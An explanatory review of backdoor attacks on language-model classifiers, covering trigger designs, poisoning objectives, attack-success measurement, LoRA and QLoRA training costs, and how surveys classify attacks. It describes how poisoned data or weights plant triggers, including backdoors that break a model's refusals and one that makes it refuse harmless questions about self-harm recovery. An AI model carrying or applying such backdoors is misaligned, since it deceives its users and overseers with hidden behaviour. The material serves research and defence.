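# Backdoor attacks on language-model classifiers: full fine-tuning, adapters and attacks without training

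## What a trigger-label backdoor is and how it is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure, a style of writing or an instruction. When the model works as a classifier, sorting texts into a fixed set of labels, the planted behaviour is a fixed answer: the model returns the label the attacker chose, the target label, whatever the text means. Take a shop that uses a language model to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. With a backdoor in place the sorting works as usual until a review contains the trigger, and then a complaint about a broken kettle comes out as positive. (For marked outputs of any kind, not only class labels, the word is "tag", which comes from Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Paladin*.)

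Few users can afford to train a language model. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) notes that limited computing power leads users to rely on openly published models or to have outside companies do the training. Someone else has then handled the weights, the data or both, and has had the opportunity to plant a backdoor.

### How a language model classifies text

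A pretrained language model is a neural network that its developer has trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, written θ, to make this quantity (the loss) small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular job. Attackers target this stage most often.

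Older models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, classify text with an extra output layer that holds one score per label. A generative model doesn't need this layer. The user gives it a prompt containing a review and a request to answer "positive" or "negative". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and whichever of the two label words is more probable is the classification. Fine-tuning the model as a classifier raises the probability of the correct label word after each training text. A class label is therefore ordinary text to the model, and a backdoor is a change that makes one label word extremely likely whenever the trigger is present.

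### The two-part training objective

Zhao and colleagues define the attack as follows. The attacker divides a training set into a clean part and a poisoned part, puts the trigger into every text of the poisoned part, and gives those texts the target label. Training on the combined set yields the poisoned weights θ_p:

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\, y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x^*;\theta),\, y_b)\right]$$

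Here x is a clean text, y is its true label, x* is a text containing the trigger, y_b is the target label, and f is the model. The clean term is small when the model labels clean texts correctly. The triggered term is small when the model assigns y_b to any text that contains the trigger.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce both the clean and triggered terms of the loss. Both are small only when the model's answer depends on whether the trigger is present, which is why the model behaves normally most of the time. Suppose the target label is "positive". A model that ignores the trigger does well on the clean term, but it still labels triggered complaints negative, so the triggered term stays high. A model that answers "positive" to everything does well on the triggered term, but it mislabels clean complaints, so the clean term stays high.

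The dependence is also easy to learn, which helps the attacker. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, describe the typical trigger as a rare feature of natural text that the attacker spuriously correlates with the target label. In the training data, the rare word almost always appears with the target label, whereas genuine signs of sentiment are spread over thousands of expressions and often conflict. Liu and colleagues add that large models have enough spare capacity to memorise a small number of odd examples.

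Written as above, the two terms look equally important. In practice the trainer averages the loss over one mixed dataset, and the number of poisoned examples decides how much the triggered term counts. If the poisoning rate (poisoned examples as a share of all training examples) is ρ, the average is

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{clean} + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{triggered}$$

and ρ is often tiny. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted the backdoors for their experiments with 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones, roughly 1%. So small a weight can be enough because the two terms barely compete. If no clean text contains "cf", then whatever the model does about "cf" costs nothing on clean texts. A common word makes a worse trigger for the same reason: it turns up in clean examples with all sorts of labels, and each of them pulls against the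 backdoor.

Attacks without training put the association between trigger and label in the prompt instead of minimising this loss. They belong to the same family only because they are meant to produce the same conditional behaviour.

### From stickers to sentence structure

Backdoor attacks began with image classifiers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered customers who outsource the training of a neural network. They showed that a dishonest trainer could return a network that had excellent accuracy on the customer's validation data but misbehaved on inputs the trainer chose. They built a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits and then one of road signs, where the trigger was a sticker placed digitally on a stop sign. In every later version of the attack, validation still misses the backdoor because the customer tests the network on ordinary inputs, which it handles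 correctly.

The first triggers used in text were rare strings, most commonly "cf". *BadApex* (2025) gives the standard set as "cf", "mn", "tq", "mb" and "bb", inserted at random into otherwise normal sentences. Many papers on language models call this word-insertion attack BadNets, and *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) credits "cf" to the 2017 *BadNets* paper, although that paper dealt with images. In a results table, the name generally means the *BadNets* method applied to words.

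A fixed sentence can also serve as the trigger. The usual example is "I watched this 3D movie", which the attacker adds to a film review. The sentence is grammatical and plausible, and it contains no opinion.

A syntactic trigger is an uncommon sentence pattern, such as an opening subordinate clause, and the attacker rewrites each poisoned text to fit it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical case, in which "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". For a style trigger, the attacker uses a rewriting model to put the text into a style such as verse, Shakespeare or the King James Bible. If the model follows written instructions, the trigger can also be in the instruction, outside the text to be classified. In an example that Zhao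 and colleagues take from the literature, the instruction "Please review these comments and share your feedback on each" makes the backdoored model classify a negative film review as positive.

A trigger can also be a topic. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the trigger for a sentiment classifier is any text about artificial intelligence, and the target label is "negative". Nobody writes a rare word like "cf" in a review by accident, so a rare-word backdoor stays inactive until the attacker, or someone the attacker has told, uses it. But people often write about artificial intelligence, and a topic backdoor would skew the results for all of them without further action by the attacker. Much of this variety, in triggers and in the labels discussed below, comes from attempts to get past human readers and automatic filters.

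### Poisoned data, poisoned weights and correct labels

In data poisoning, the attacker alters a dataset and someone else trains on it. In weight poisoning, the attacker does the training and distributes a model, or a small add-on file for a model, whose weights already contain the backdoor. Fendley and colleagues call attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure "model poisoning", and they rightly complain that the literature often uses "poisoning" without specifying which kind.

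This difference affects how to interpret the results. Someone who contributes data to a public collection can usually supply only a small part of it and does not choose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data or even the model. Someone who ships finished weights chooses all of these and can poison as many examples as they like. *BadApex* contaminates about 20% of the training data, which would be 2,000 examples in a set of 10,000. That is feasible for an attacker who trains the model themselves, but it seems unrealistic for one who slips bad examples into another team's dataset. The distinction is less clear in experiments, because many studies of data poisoning assume that the attacker knows how the victim will train, as Fendley and colleagues note.

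A defender who receives poisoned data can at least inspect the examples before training, but one who downloads poisoned weights has only the weights. Iwahana and colleagues treat these as separate defence problems, one for a model's trainer and one for its recipient.

The attacker also chooses whether to change the labels. In the basic attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a negative review and changes its label to "positive", so the poisoned example is plainly mislabelled. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive, so every poisoned example has its correct label. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to a negative review.

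Clean-label attacks need more poisoned examples than attacks that change labels. If a glowing review contains "cf" and is labelled "positive", the model can predict the label from the review alone. Once it has learned sentiment, its loss on that example is already low, so the example does little to teach it the trigger. If a scathing review containing "cf" is labelled "positive", only the trigger explains the label. Fendley and colleagues report that one attack, which needs unusually little poisoned data, reached a 90% success rate by poisoning 0.145% of the training data when it altered labels and 1.5% when it did not, or about 15 and 150 examples in a training set of 10,000.

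"Correct" in this definition means correct as judged by a human reader. A small mark added to a photograph of a dog does not change what the photograph shows, but adding "no" to a sentence or rewriting it as a poem may change its meaning, and with it the correct label. Researchers seldom pay people to relabel the rewritten texts and mostly assume that the label stays the same. This assumption also causes problems for measurement.

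### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of triggered test inputs labelled } y_b}{\text{number of triggered test inputs}}$$

Clean accuracy is ordinary accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) are of little use alone. If the attacker's target label is "positive", a model that answers "positive" to everything has an ASR of 100%, and only its clean accuracy, around 50% on a balanced two-label test, shows that it is broken. Clean accuracy also needs to be compared with the same model's score on the same task without poisoning. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), which uses five classification datasets and two models of about seven billion parameters, clean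 accuracy runs from 0.840 to 0.968 with an ASR of at least 0.987, but whether 0.840 is a good result depends on that baseline. The loss is usually small. Fendley and colleagues report that higher poisoning rates reduce clean accuracy by 1 to 2% on average.

The definition of ASR does not specify which inputs to include in the test. If the target label is "positive", including positive reviews with the trigger added can inflate the ASR, because a model without a backdoor will also label them "positive".

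In a hypothetical example, a two-label test contains 400 inputs, all with the trigger. The target label is the true label for 200 of them and the wrong label for the other 200. The test is run on a model with a backdoor and on a clean model, which was trained without poisoned examples.

| Triggered test inputs | Backdoored model gives the target label | Clean model gives the target label |
|---|---|---|
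| 200 non-target inputs | 190 (95%) | 8 (4%) |
| 200 target-class inputs | 196 (98%) | 196 (98%) |
| All 400 | 386 (96.5%) | 204 (51%) |

Counted on non-target inputs, the ASR is 95% against a baseline of 4%, so the backdoor accounts for 91 percentage points. Counted on all inputs, the same two models give a higher ASR of 96.5%, but the baseline rises to 51% and the difference falls to 45.5 points. On this second count, an attack that failed completely would still score 51%, and one that worked on only 80 of the 200 non-target inputs would score 69%. With four equally common labels, counting all inputs still inflates the ASR, but by less, because the target class makes up only a quarter of the test set.

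Readers of a published ASR should check whether it excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, and what a clean model scores on the same triggered inputs. Without that clean-model baseline, an ASR in the high nineties still usually indicates a working backdoor, but one between 50% and 80% on a two-label task can mean very little.

Papers also differ in what they count as a success. Under the definition above, the model must give the target label. *BadLingual* (2025) instead defines the ASR for classification as the probability of any misclassification on the poisoned test set. The definitions agree when there are two labels and only non-target inputs, because the target is then the only wrong label. With four labels, they can differ. If the target is "World" and the model labels a triggered sports story "Business", the attack succeeds under *BadLingual*'s definition but fails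 under the one above.

None of this is only a textbook worry. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained pairs of models, one on clean data and one on partly poisoned data, and ran both on the same triggered test sets. They proposed to report the difference between the two success rates, which they named the attack success rate difference. The results for BERT, in per cent, include these (the last column is a subtraction of the two before it):

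| Trigger and dataset | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, SST-2 (film reviews) | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Syntax, SST-2 | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Syntax, AG News (news topics) | 6.02 | 94.09 | 88.07 |
| Poetry style, SST-2 | 79.45 | 93.35 | 13.90 |
| Poetry style, AG News | 82.27 | 95.64 | 13.37 |
| Poetry style, hate speech | 88.55 | 90.04 | 1.49 |

All six backdoored models exceed a 90% attack success rate, the level at which, according to Fendley and colleagues, researchers commonly declare an attack successful. That judgment is right for the rare-word trigger, but with the poetry trigger on the hate-speech data, the backdoor adds only 1.5 percentage points, and a model without a backdoor comes within two points of 90%.

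Shen and colleagues offer two reasons why clean models do so badly on restyled text. The rewriting can produce sentences so unlike the training data that the model misclassifies them. They flagged 21.1% of the SST-2 poetry test set as such text. The rewriting can also change the meaning, so that a negative sentence becomes positive and the model's correct answer is counted as a successful attack. They found such cases by reading through suspicious examples. These two reasons may not explain the whole result. On AG News, which has four labels, a merely confused model should spread its mistakes across the labels, but 82% of the answers fell on one.

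Style backdoors do have some effect. With the Bible style on SST-2, the gap between the backdoored and clean models was 14.72 points for BERT and 17.76 for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, so some association between style and label did form. A wrong answer also matters to the person who gets it, whatever caused it. But an attack that would have worked just as well on a clean model did not need a backdoor, and Shen and colleagues argue that it should then be compared with adversarial attacks, which alter the input to fool an unmodified model. The difference from a clean model is the relevant measure of how well a method plants backdoors, but many papers do not report it.

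### Why classification became the usual test

Researchers have learned most of what they know about backdoors in language models from classifiers, largely for practical reasons. A classifier has only a few possible outputs, so a program can score an attack by comparing the answer with the target label, and no one has to judge whether a text is harmful or biased. Suitable datasets also already existed. SST-2 contains about 67,000 sentences from film reviews, labelled "negative" or "positive". AG News contains 120,000 news items in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Many attacks have been tested on these two datasets, so their results can be compared, subject to the cautions above. *A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (2023) lists 23 datasets for text classification and notes that translation, question answering and summarisation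 had received much less attention.

Classification is probably also an easier target than generation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the association between trigger and output is simpler to learn when there are only a few labels than when answers are open-ended, and that the difficulty grows with the number of labels, especially for attacks without fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) gives much the same explanation. Both present it only as a possibility ("may be"). It is plausible given the loss, because a classification attack has to shift probability onto a single word, while a generation attack has to shift it along a whole sequence. If so, success rates on SST-2 are something like an upper bound, and are weak evidence of how readily the same method would make a model write a convincing false summary.

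A classification test also doesn't measure damage to a model's other abilities. Clean accuracy on sentiment is enough for BERT with a sentiment layer, because classifying sentiment is all it does. But a general-purpose model can get worse at other tasks while its clean accuracy on film reviews holds steady. Zhao and colleagues describe a fine-tuning attack that had a high success rate and made the model worse at translation.

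Measuring ASR on generated text raises additional problems. Iwahana and colleagues study backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Their ASR is the share of 99 triggered harmful prompts for which a keyword search finds no refusal in the answer. A reply that rambles or misunderstands the request therefore counts as a success if it avoids the usual refusal phrases. With so few prompts, each one changes the ASR by about one percentage point. To measure clean performance, they ask another language model to grade answers from 0 to 10. Other attacks aim at a tone, such as insults in a summary, and score it on a sliding scale. An ASR of 90% for one of these attacks measures something very different from an ASR of 90% on SST-2.

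Surveys still say that most backdoor attacks on language models target classification, which was a fair description of the field until about 2024. That year, Li, Huang and colleagues introduced *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark for text generation with over 200 experiments on eight attack strategies, on the grounds that earlier work had concentrated on images and classification. A year later, Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning. Many used sentiment analysis and other classification tasks, but the review placed 26 in a category for unusual tasks, including code generation, image generation and training models on human preferences. The other 39 are not necessarily all about classification, so the review does not establish whether most of the papers studied it.

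The 2026 papers move further towards generated text. *The Invitation Trap* (2026) says that early attacks focused on text classification and that research has since expanded to generative tasks and multi-turn conversations. *Patcher* (2026) studies how to repair backdoored models, and all five of its default attacks are meant to break a model's refusals. It uses SST-2 and AG News only to check that the repaired model is still useful. Iwahana and colleagues also concentrate on refusals.

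Recent studies still attack classifiers, though. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* deals only with classifiers, covering sentiment, question type, toxicity and news topic, and other studies test both classification and generation. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses two generation datasets and two classification datasets. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tests sentiment labels, multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests. For the open-ended requests, the planted behaviour is a refusal to answer harmless questions about topics such as recovery from self-harm. These few papers can't establish how common each task is, and nobody seems to have counted the attacks of 2025 and 2026 by task. New research has nevertheless moved towards generated text, while classification remains in use as a test that takes little effort and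 makes results easy to compare. The claim that "most attacks target classification" now describes the accumulated literature more than current work.

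## The three ways to plant a backdoor, ordered by training cost

Zhao and colleagues sort backdoor attacks on large language models by how much of the model someone has to train: all of its weights, a small set of added weights, or none. Earlier surveys mostly focused on trigger design or on special settings such as training across many users' devices. Zhao and colleagues chose training instead because fine-tuning a model, and therefore planting a backdoor that way, takes more computing power as models grow. Their categories therefore also run from the attacks that need the most hardware to those that need the least.

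### What changes, and for how long

Full-parameter fine-tuning adjusts all the weights θ to reduce the two-part loss. The attacker needs access to the training data or the training run. The association between trigger and label is then stored in the model's own weights, so anyone who copies the model also copies the backdoor. The backdoor has no fixed lifetime, but later training on clean data can weaken it, because a network tends to lose earlier learning when it trains on something new (catastrophic forgetting).

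Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) reduces the same loss but holds θ fixed and trains only a small set of other parameters, φ:

$$\phi_p = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta,\phi),\, y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x^*;\theta,\phi),\, y_b)\right]$$

The trained φ is the adapter. The base model is unchanged, and the backdoor exists only when the user runs the two together. The attacker needs either access to the data that someone else will use to train an adapter, or a victim who will download a finished adapter.

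A fine-tuning-free attack leaves the model's parameters θ unchanged. The prompt usually links the trigger to the attacker's chosen label through an instruction or a few worked examples containing the trigger. The backdoor lasts as long as that text stays in the prompt, which could be months if it is in a chatbot's system prompt, but text in a single query affects only the answer to that query.

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues say that attacks without fine-tuning have the advantage of needing no permission to alter training data or weights. But the attacker still has to get text into a prompt that someone else relies on. For ICLAttack, which poisons the examples in the prompt, they assume that the attacker can access the entire deployment process. TA2, which they also list as an attack without fine-tuning, adds vectors to the model's internal activations while it runs, so the attacker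 needs control of the running model.

### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, now the best-known form of PEFT. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Each takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes the result on. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where the update ΔW has as many entries as W itself. LoRA leaves W alone and builds the update from two thin matrices, B and A:

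$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number such as 8 or 16. A maps the k numbers in x to r numbers, and B maps those r numbers to the d outputs. The factor α/r, where α is a constant, scales the update. Zhao and colleagues describe the same method but write the product as AB and leave out the scaling. Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the base model.

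The full matrix has d × k weights, and a LoRA update of rank r has r × (d + k). A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, and its rank-16 update has 16 × 8192 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. At rank 8, the example in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the share is 0.39%. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two was enough on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288.

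The adapter's total parameter count depends on which matrices get an update. The original seven-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4096 by 4096 and three larger matrices of 4096 by 11,008. Rank-16 updates on all seven come to about 40 million parameters, roughly 0.6% of the model. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and their smallest GPT-3 adapter updated only the query and value matrices. Rank-16 updates on those two would come to 8.4 million parameters on this Llama model. The 40 million figure is more realistic for current use. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) could not match full fine-tuning on a seven-billion-parameter Llama by updating only the query and value matrices. They needed updates on every linear layer, while the choice of rank made no difference to performance.

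The owner of an adapter can also merge it into the base model by computing W + (α/r)BA once and saving the sum as ordinary weights. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to allow this so that the adapted model would run as fast as the original. If the adapter contains a backdoor, whoever receives the merged model gets one set of full-size weights and has no separate adapter to unload, though anyone who kept B and A can recover the clean base by subtracting (α/r)BA.

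Two other kinds of PEFT recur in the literature on backdoors. Prompt-tuning freezes the model's weights and trains a "soft prompt", a short series of vectors placed before the input as if they were text. P-tuning generates such vectors with a small additional network, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*.

### How much memory each route takes

Most of the memory in full fine-tuning stores values needed to update the weights. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains, one of the gradient (the direction in which to move the parameter) and one of the squared gradient. A common setup needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two averages. A model with seven billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB, plus memory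 for activations, the intermediate results that training has to store.

With LoRA, the seven billion frozen weights need no gradients or averages, so they take only 2 bytes each, or 14 GB. The 40 million adapter parameters still take 16 bytes each, but that adds only 0.64 GB. The total is about 14.6 GB, an eighth of the memory needed for full fine-tuning.

The published figures also show that LoRA saves memory, but they give less support for the size of the saving estimated above. Dettmers and colleagues report that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion parameters needs more than 780 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter, which matches the recipe without the more precise copy of the weights. At that rate, a seven-billion-parameter model would need 84 GB. Hu and colleagues give 1.2 TB for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. That is about 7 bytes per parameter, or 48 GB for the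 smaller model. LoRA cut their figure to 350 GB, the size of GPT-3's weights at 2 bytes each. LoRA therefore reduces memory by a factor of a little over three in their figures and nearly eight in the estimate above. The difference comes almost entirely from the figures for full fine-tuning.

The LoRA estimate is too low because it leaves out activations. Training an adapter in an early layer means passing the error signal back through all the frozen layers above it, which requires keeping intermediate results from those layers in memory. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports a measured memory peak of 19.06 GiB (about 20.5 GB) for 16-bit LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B. That model has about 7.6 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 15 GB and everything else about 5 GB.

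*FinLoRA* (2024) reports a much higher figure of 30.91 GB for 16-bit LoRA on Llama 3 8B, whose weights take 16.06 GB. Activations probably don't explain the difference, because they grow with batch size and the reported figure is the same for batches of four and eight. The figure is close to the size of eight billion weights at 4 bytes each, so the base model may have been running at double the intended precision. With the base model compressed to 8 bits, the same table lists 11.41 GB, in line with the other sources.

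QLoRA is based on that compression. Dettmers and colleagues store each frozen weight in 4 bits, convert it back to 16 bits whenever a calculation needs it, and train an ordinary 16-bit LoRA adapter on top. For a seven-billion-parameter model and a batch size of one, they report that the compressed base takes 5,048 MB and the LoRA weights take 26 MB. Gradients passing through the network take another 567 MB, or 18 MB if the computer recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them. Apart from those gradients, the adapter is by far the part that takes the least extra memory to enlarge. The table lists the totals, and its last column divides each by the number of parameters in the base model.

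| Training run | Memory | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 7 billion (estimate) | 112 GB | 16 |
| Full fine-tuning, 65 billion (Dettmers and colleagues) | over 780 GB | 12 |
| Full fine-tuning, 175 billion (Hu and colleagues) | 1.2 TB | 7 |
| LoRA, 7 billion (estimate) | 14.6 GB | 2.1 |
| LoRA, 175 billion (Hu and colleagues) | 350 GB | 2 |
| LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B (*AQLoRA*) | 20.5 GB | 2.7 |
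| QLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B (*AQLoRA*) | 10.8 GB | 1.4 |
| QLoRA, 65 billion (Dettmers and colleagues) | under 48 GB | 0.7 |

A single 80 GB data-centre card cannot hold 112 GB, but 20.5 GB just fits on a 24 GB consumer card. With QLoRA, one card can train much larger models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to current training practice, puts a compressed base model of 30 billion parameters at about 18 GB, but warns that converting it from 16 bits briefly needs some 80 GB of disk and system memory.

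LoRA saves much less time than memory. The model still computes with all the frozen weights, and Hu and colleagues report a speed-up of only 25% on GPT-3. Storage shrinks the most, from 350 GB for a full copy of GPT-3 to 35 MB for one adapter. A file of that size is easy to share, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of trained LoRA modules are publicly available.

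For the small models in much of the older research, the resources each method needs for training hardly matter to an attacker. To backdoor a sentiment classifier built on BERT-base, for example, an attacker could fully fine-tune all of its roughly 110 million parameters. Even at 16 bytes each, that takes under 2 GB of memory plus activations.

### Who pays for the training

Ranking the attacks by training cost doesn't show who pays. In weight poisoning, the attacker pays the costs given above, so switching from full fine-tuning to QLoRA could determine whether they can afford the attack at all.

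In data poisoning, the victim pays for the training, because they wanted a fine-tuned model anyway. If 150 poisoned reviews in a set of 10,000 are enough, the attacker has to write 150 reviews and get them into the dataset, whether the victim then trains seven billion parameters or 40 million. The victim's choice of method may change how well the attack works, but it doesn't change how much work the attacker has to do. Zhao and colleagues write that the computing demands of full fine-tuning make attacks harder to deploy. This is true for attackers who train the model themselves, but largely irrelevant to those who only supply data.

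Data poisoning can still require computing power, though. A careful attacker may want to test the attack on a similar model first. Some attacks also search for an effective trigger instead of picking one like "cf". Qiang and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, use gradients to find theirs, so they need a model on which to compute them. TrojLLM repeatedly queries a commercial model through its paid interface and uses reinforcement learning to improve the trigger. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, but the attacker has to pay for the queries.

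Attacks through the prompt need no training, but they add a running cost. The model has to process the poisoned instruction or examples with every query, and whoever operates the model, usually the victim, pays for the extra text. A one-sentence instruction adds almost nothing. A set of 16 worked examples, as in one of the experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Zhao and colleagues summarise, could easily be many times longer than the review to be classified. Over enough queries, this could cost more than training a small adapter once. If the task needed examples, though, the victim would have paid for some anyway.

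### Where the sorting goes wrong

The three definitions are clear, but the survey doesn't apply them consistently. It places all attacks on instruction tuning under PEFT. Instruction tuning means training a model on pairs of instructions and responses, which can be done by updating every weight or by training a LoRA adapter. An attack that poisons this data belongs under PEFT only if the experiment used PEFT.

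Its section on full-parameter fine-tuning has the opposite problem, because it includes two attacks that don't fully fine-tune the model. BadEdit directly edits a small number of weights, which is neither full fine-tuning nor PEFT in the usual sense. PoisonedRAG attacks systems that look up documents in a database before they answer. The attacker adds a few texts containing a false answer to a target question, the system retrieves them when a user asks that question, and the model repeats the false answer. No weights change, so by the survey's own definition PoisonedRAG is an attack without fine-tuning, though it differs in that the poisoned text is stored in a database until the system retrieves it.

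Some classifications look like simple mistakes. Zhao and colleagues discuss the Composite Backdoor Attack under prompt-tuning, perhaps because it places triggers in several parts of the prompt. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attack used QLoRA. Prompt-tuning and QLoRA are both PEFT methods, so the error doesn't change which of the three categories the attack belongs to, but it would mislead someone looking for attacks on LoRA.

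*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* groups attacks differently, into four classes: poisoning a pretrained model that the victim will later fine-tune in full, attacking through PEFT, poisoning a finished model that the victim will use as it is, and attacking large language models. It combines these classes with three levels of attacker access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's model and training data, as when the victim outsources the whole training job. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and the task but not the victim's data or fine-tuning method. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model or gather data from public sources.

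Of the three schemes, this one best shows whether a backdoor has to survive someone else's training. A backdoor in a pretrained model has to survive it, unlike one in a finished classifier. Since an attacker who targets a pretrained model doesn't have the victim's data, they have to train on a substitute and hope that the backdoor carries over. Zhao and colleagues' scheme puts both cases under full-parameter fine-tuning, although attacking a pretrained model is much harder. This scheme separates them, but its class for large language models is defined by the kind of model and overlaps with all the others, so a LoRA attack on a large model could go in two classes.

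Zhou and colleagues sort attacks by the phase in which they take place: pre-training, fine-tuning or inference (use of the finished model). Their table also lists the attacker's access, the type of trigger and the known defences for each attack. This arrangement is the most practical for a defender, because the phase determines what to inspect: the downloaded model, the fine-tuning data or the prompt. But the phase labels are imprecise. BadEdit appears under pre-training, although it alters an already pre-trained model, and the text discusses the Composite Backdoor Attack under fine-tuning while the table lists it under pre-training. The access labels are also inconsistent, since the introduction classes attacks that need training or fine-tuning data as white-box, but the table marks several data-poisoning attacks as gray-box.

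The three surveys often file the same attack in different places:

| Attack | Zhao and colleagues | *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET (GPT-4 writes templates that act as triggers) | Full-parameter fine-tuning | PEFT | Pre-training |
| ProAttack (the ordinary prompt is the trigger) | Full-parameter fine-tuning | PEFT | Fine-tuning |
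| TrojLLM (queries find the trigger) | PEFT | Large language models | Inference |
| Virtual Prompt Injection (poisoned instruction data) | PEFT | Large language models | Fine-tuning |

Some of this is only a difference in headings, since PEFT is a form of fine-tuning. But one survey classes TARGET and ProAttack as full-parameter attacks and another classes them as PEFT attacks, and the two surveys can't both be right about the same experiment. Zhao and colleagues' division is still the most useful for working out what hardware an attack needs and where the association ends up, provided that attacks are sorted by what each experiment trained rather than by the survey's headings. The same sorting is needed to tell whether PEFT is the most common route, because moving the instruction-tuning attacks alone would change the count.

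## Attacks that train every parameter

In full fine-tuning, the training program treats a poisoned example like any other. For example, an attacker might add "cf" to a scathing film review and label it "positive". The program runs the review through the model, which gives "positive" a probability of perhaps 2%, so the loss is high. The program then computes the gradient and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

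### What one poisoned example does to the weights

With billions of weights, a gradient is hard to interpret. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, reason from a much simpler classifier, which has one weight w for each word or short phrase and counts how often each occurs in the text (x):

$$P(\text{positive} \mid x) = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

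The function σ turns any sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If the training label is "positive", the gradient for the trigger's weight w_T is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -x_T\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{positive} \mid x)\bigr)$$

Training moves the weight against the gradient, so w_T rises in proportion to the model's error, 1 − P. For the scathing review, with P at 0.02, the increase is 0.98 times the learning rate. For a correctly labeled glowing review that contains "cf", P might already be 0.95, so the increase is only 0.05 times the learning rate, about a twentieth as much. This is why clean-label attacks are weak. The increases also shrink as w_T grows, because the model becomes less wrong about triggered texts.

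The same step also raises the weights of "lifeless" and "dull", which appear in the poisoned review, but the many clean negative reviews containing those words push their weights back down. If no clean review contains "cf", nothing pushes w_T down. Over many steps, w_T therefore keeps its gains, and the classifier learns to use "cf" as a sign of the target label, which it reliably is in the training data. Clean accuracy hardly changes because x_T is zero in any text without the trigger, so w_T has no effect there.

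In a real language model, the closest thing to w_T is the trigger's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, expect fine-tuning to change a rare word's embedding very little, since the word seldom appears in the data. The model uses most of its other weights on every text, so a poisoned example that changes them can also disturb its behaviour on clean texts. The clean examples, which are far more numerous, have to correct this damage.

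The linear picture also has mixed experimental support. Wan and colleagues used it to select 100 poisoned examples and compared them with 100 chosen at random. On toxicity tasks, the selected examples caused 70.7% misclassification, compared with 37.7% for the random ones. On sentiment tasks, the random examples caused more misclassification, at 83.8% compared with 69.2% for the selected ones.

### Four experiments, from rare words to ordinary prompts

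Kurita and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a pretrained model and a victim who downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. They used BERT-base and state that they fine-tuned all its weights. Half of the attacker's training examples contained triggers, which would be about 33,000 examples in a set the size of SST-2. Their "label flip rate" is the stricter kind of ASR because they measured it only on inputs outside the target class.

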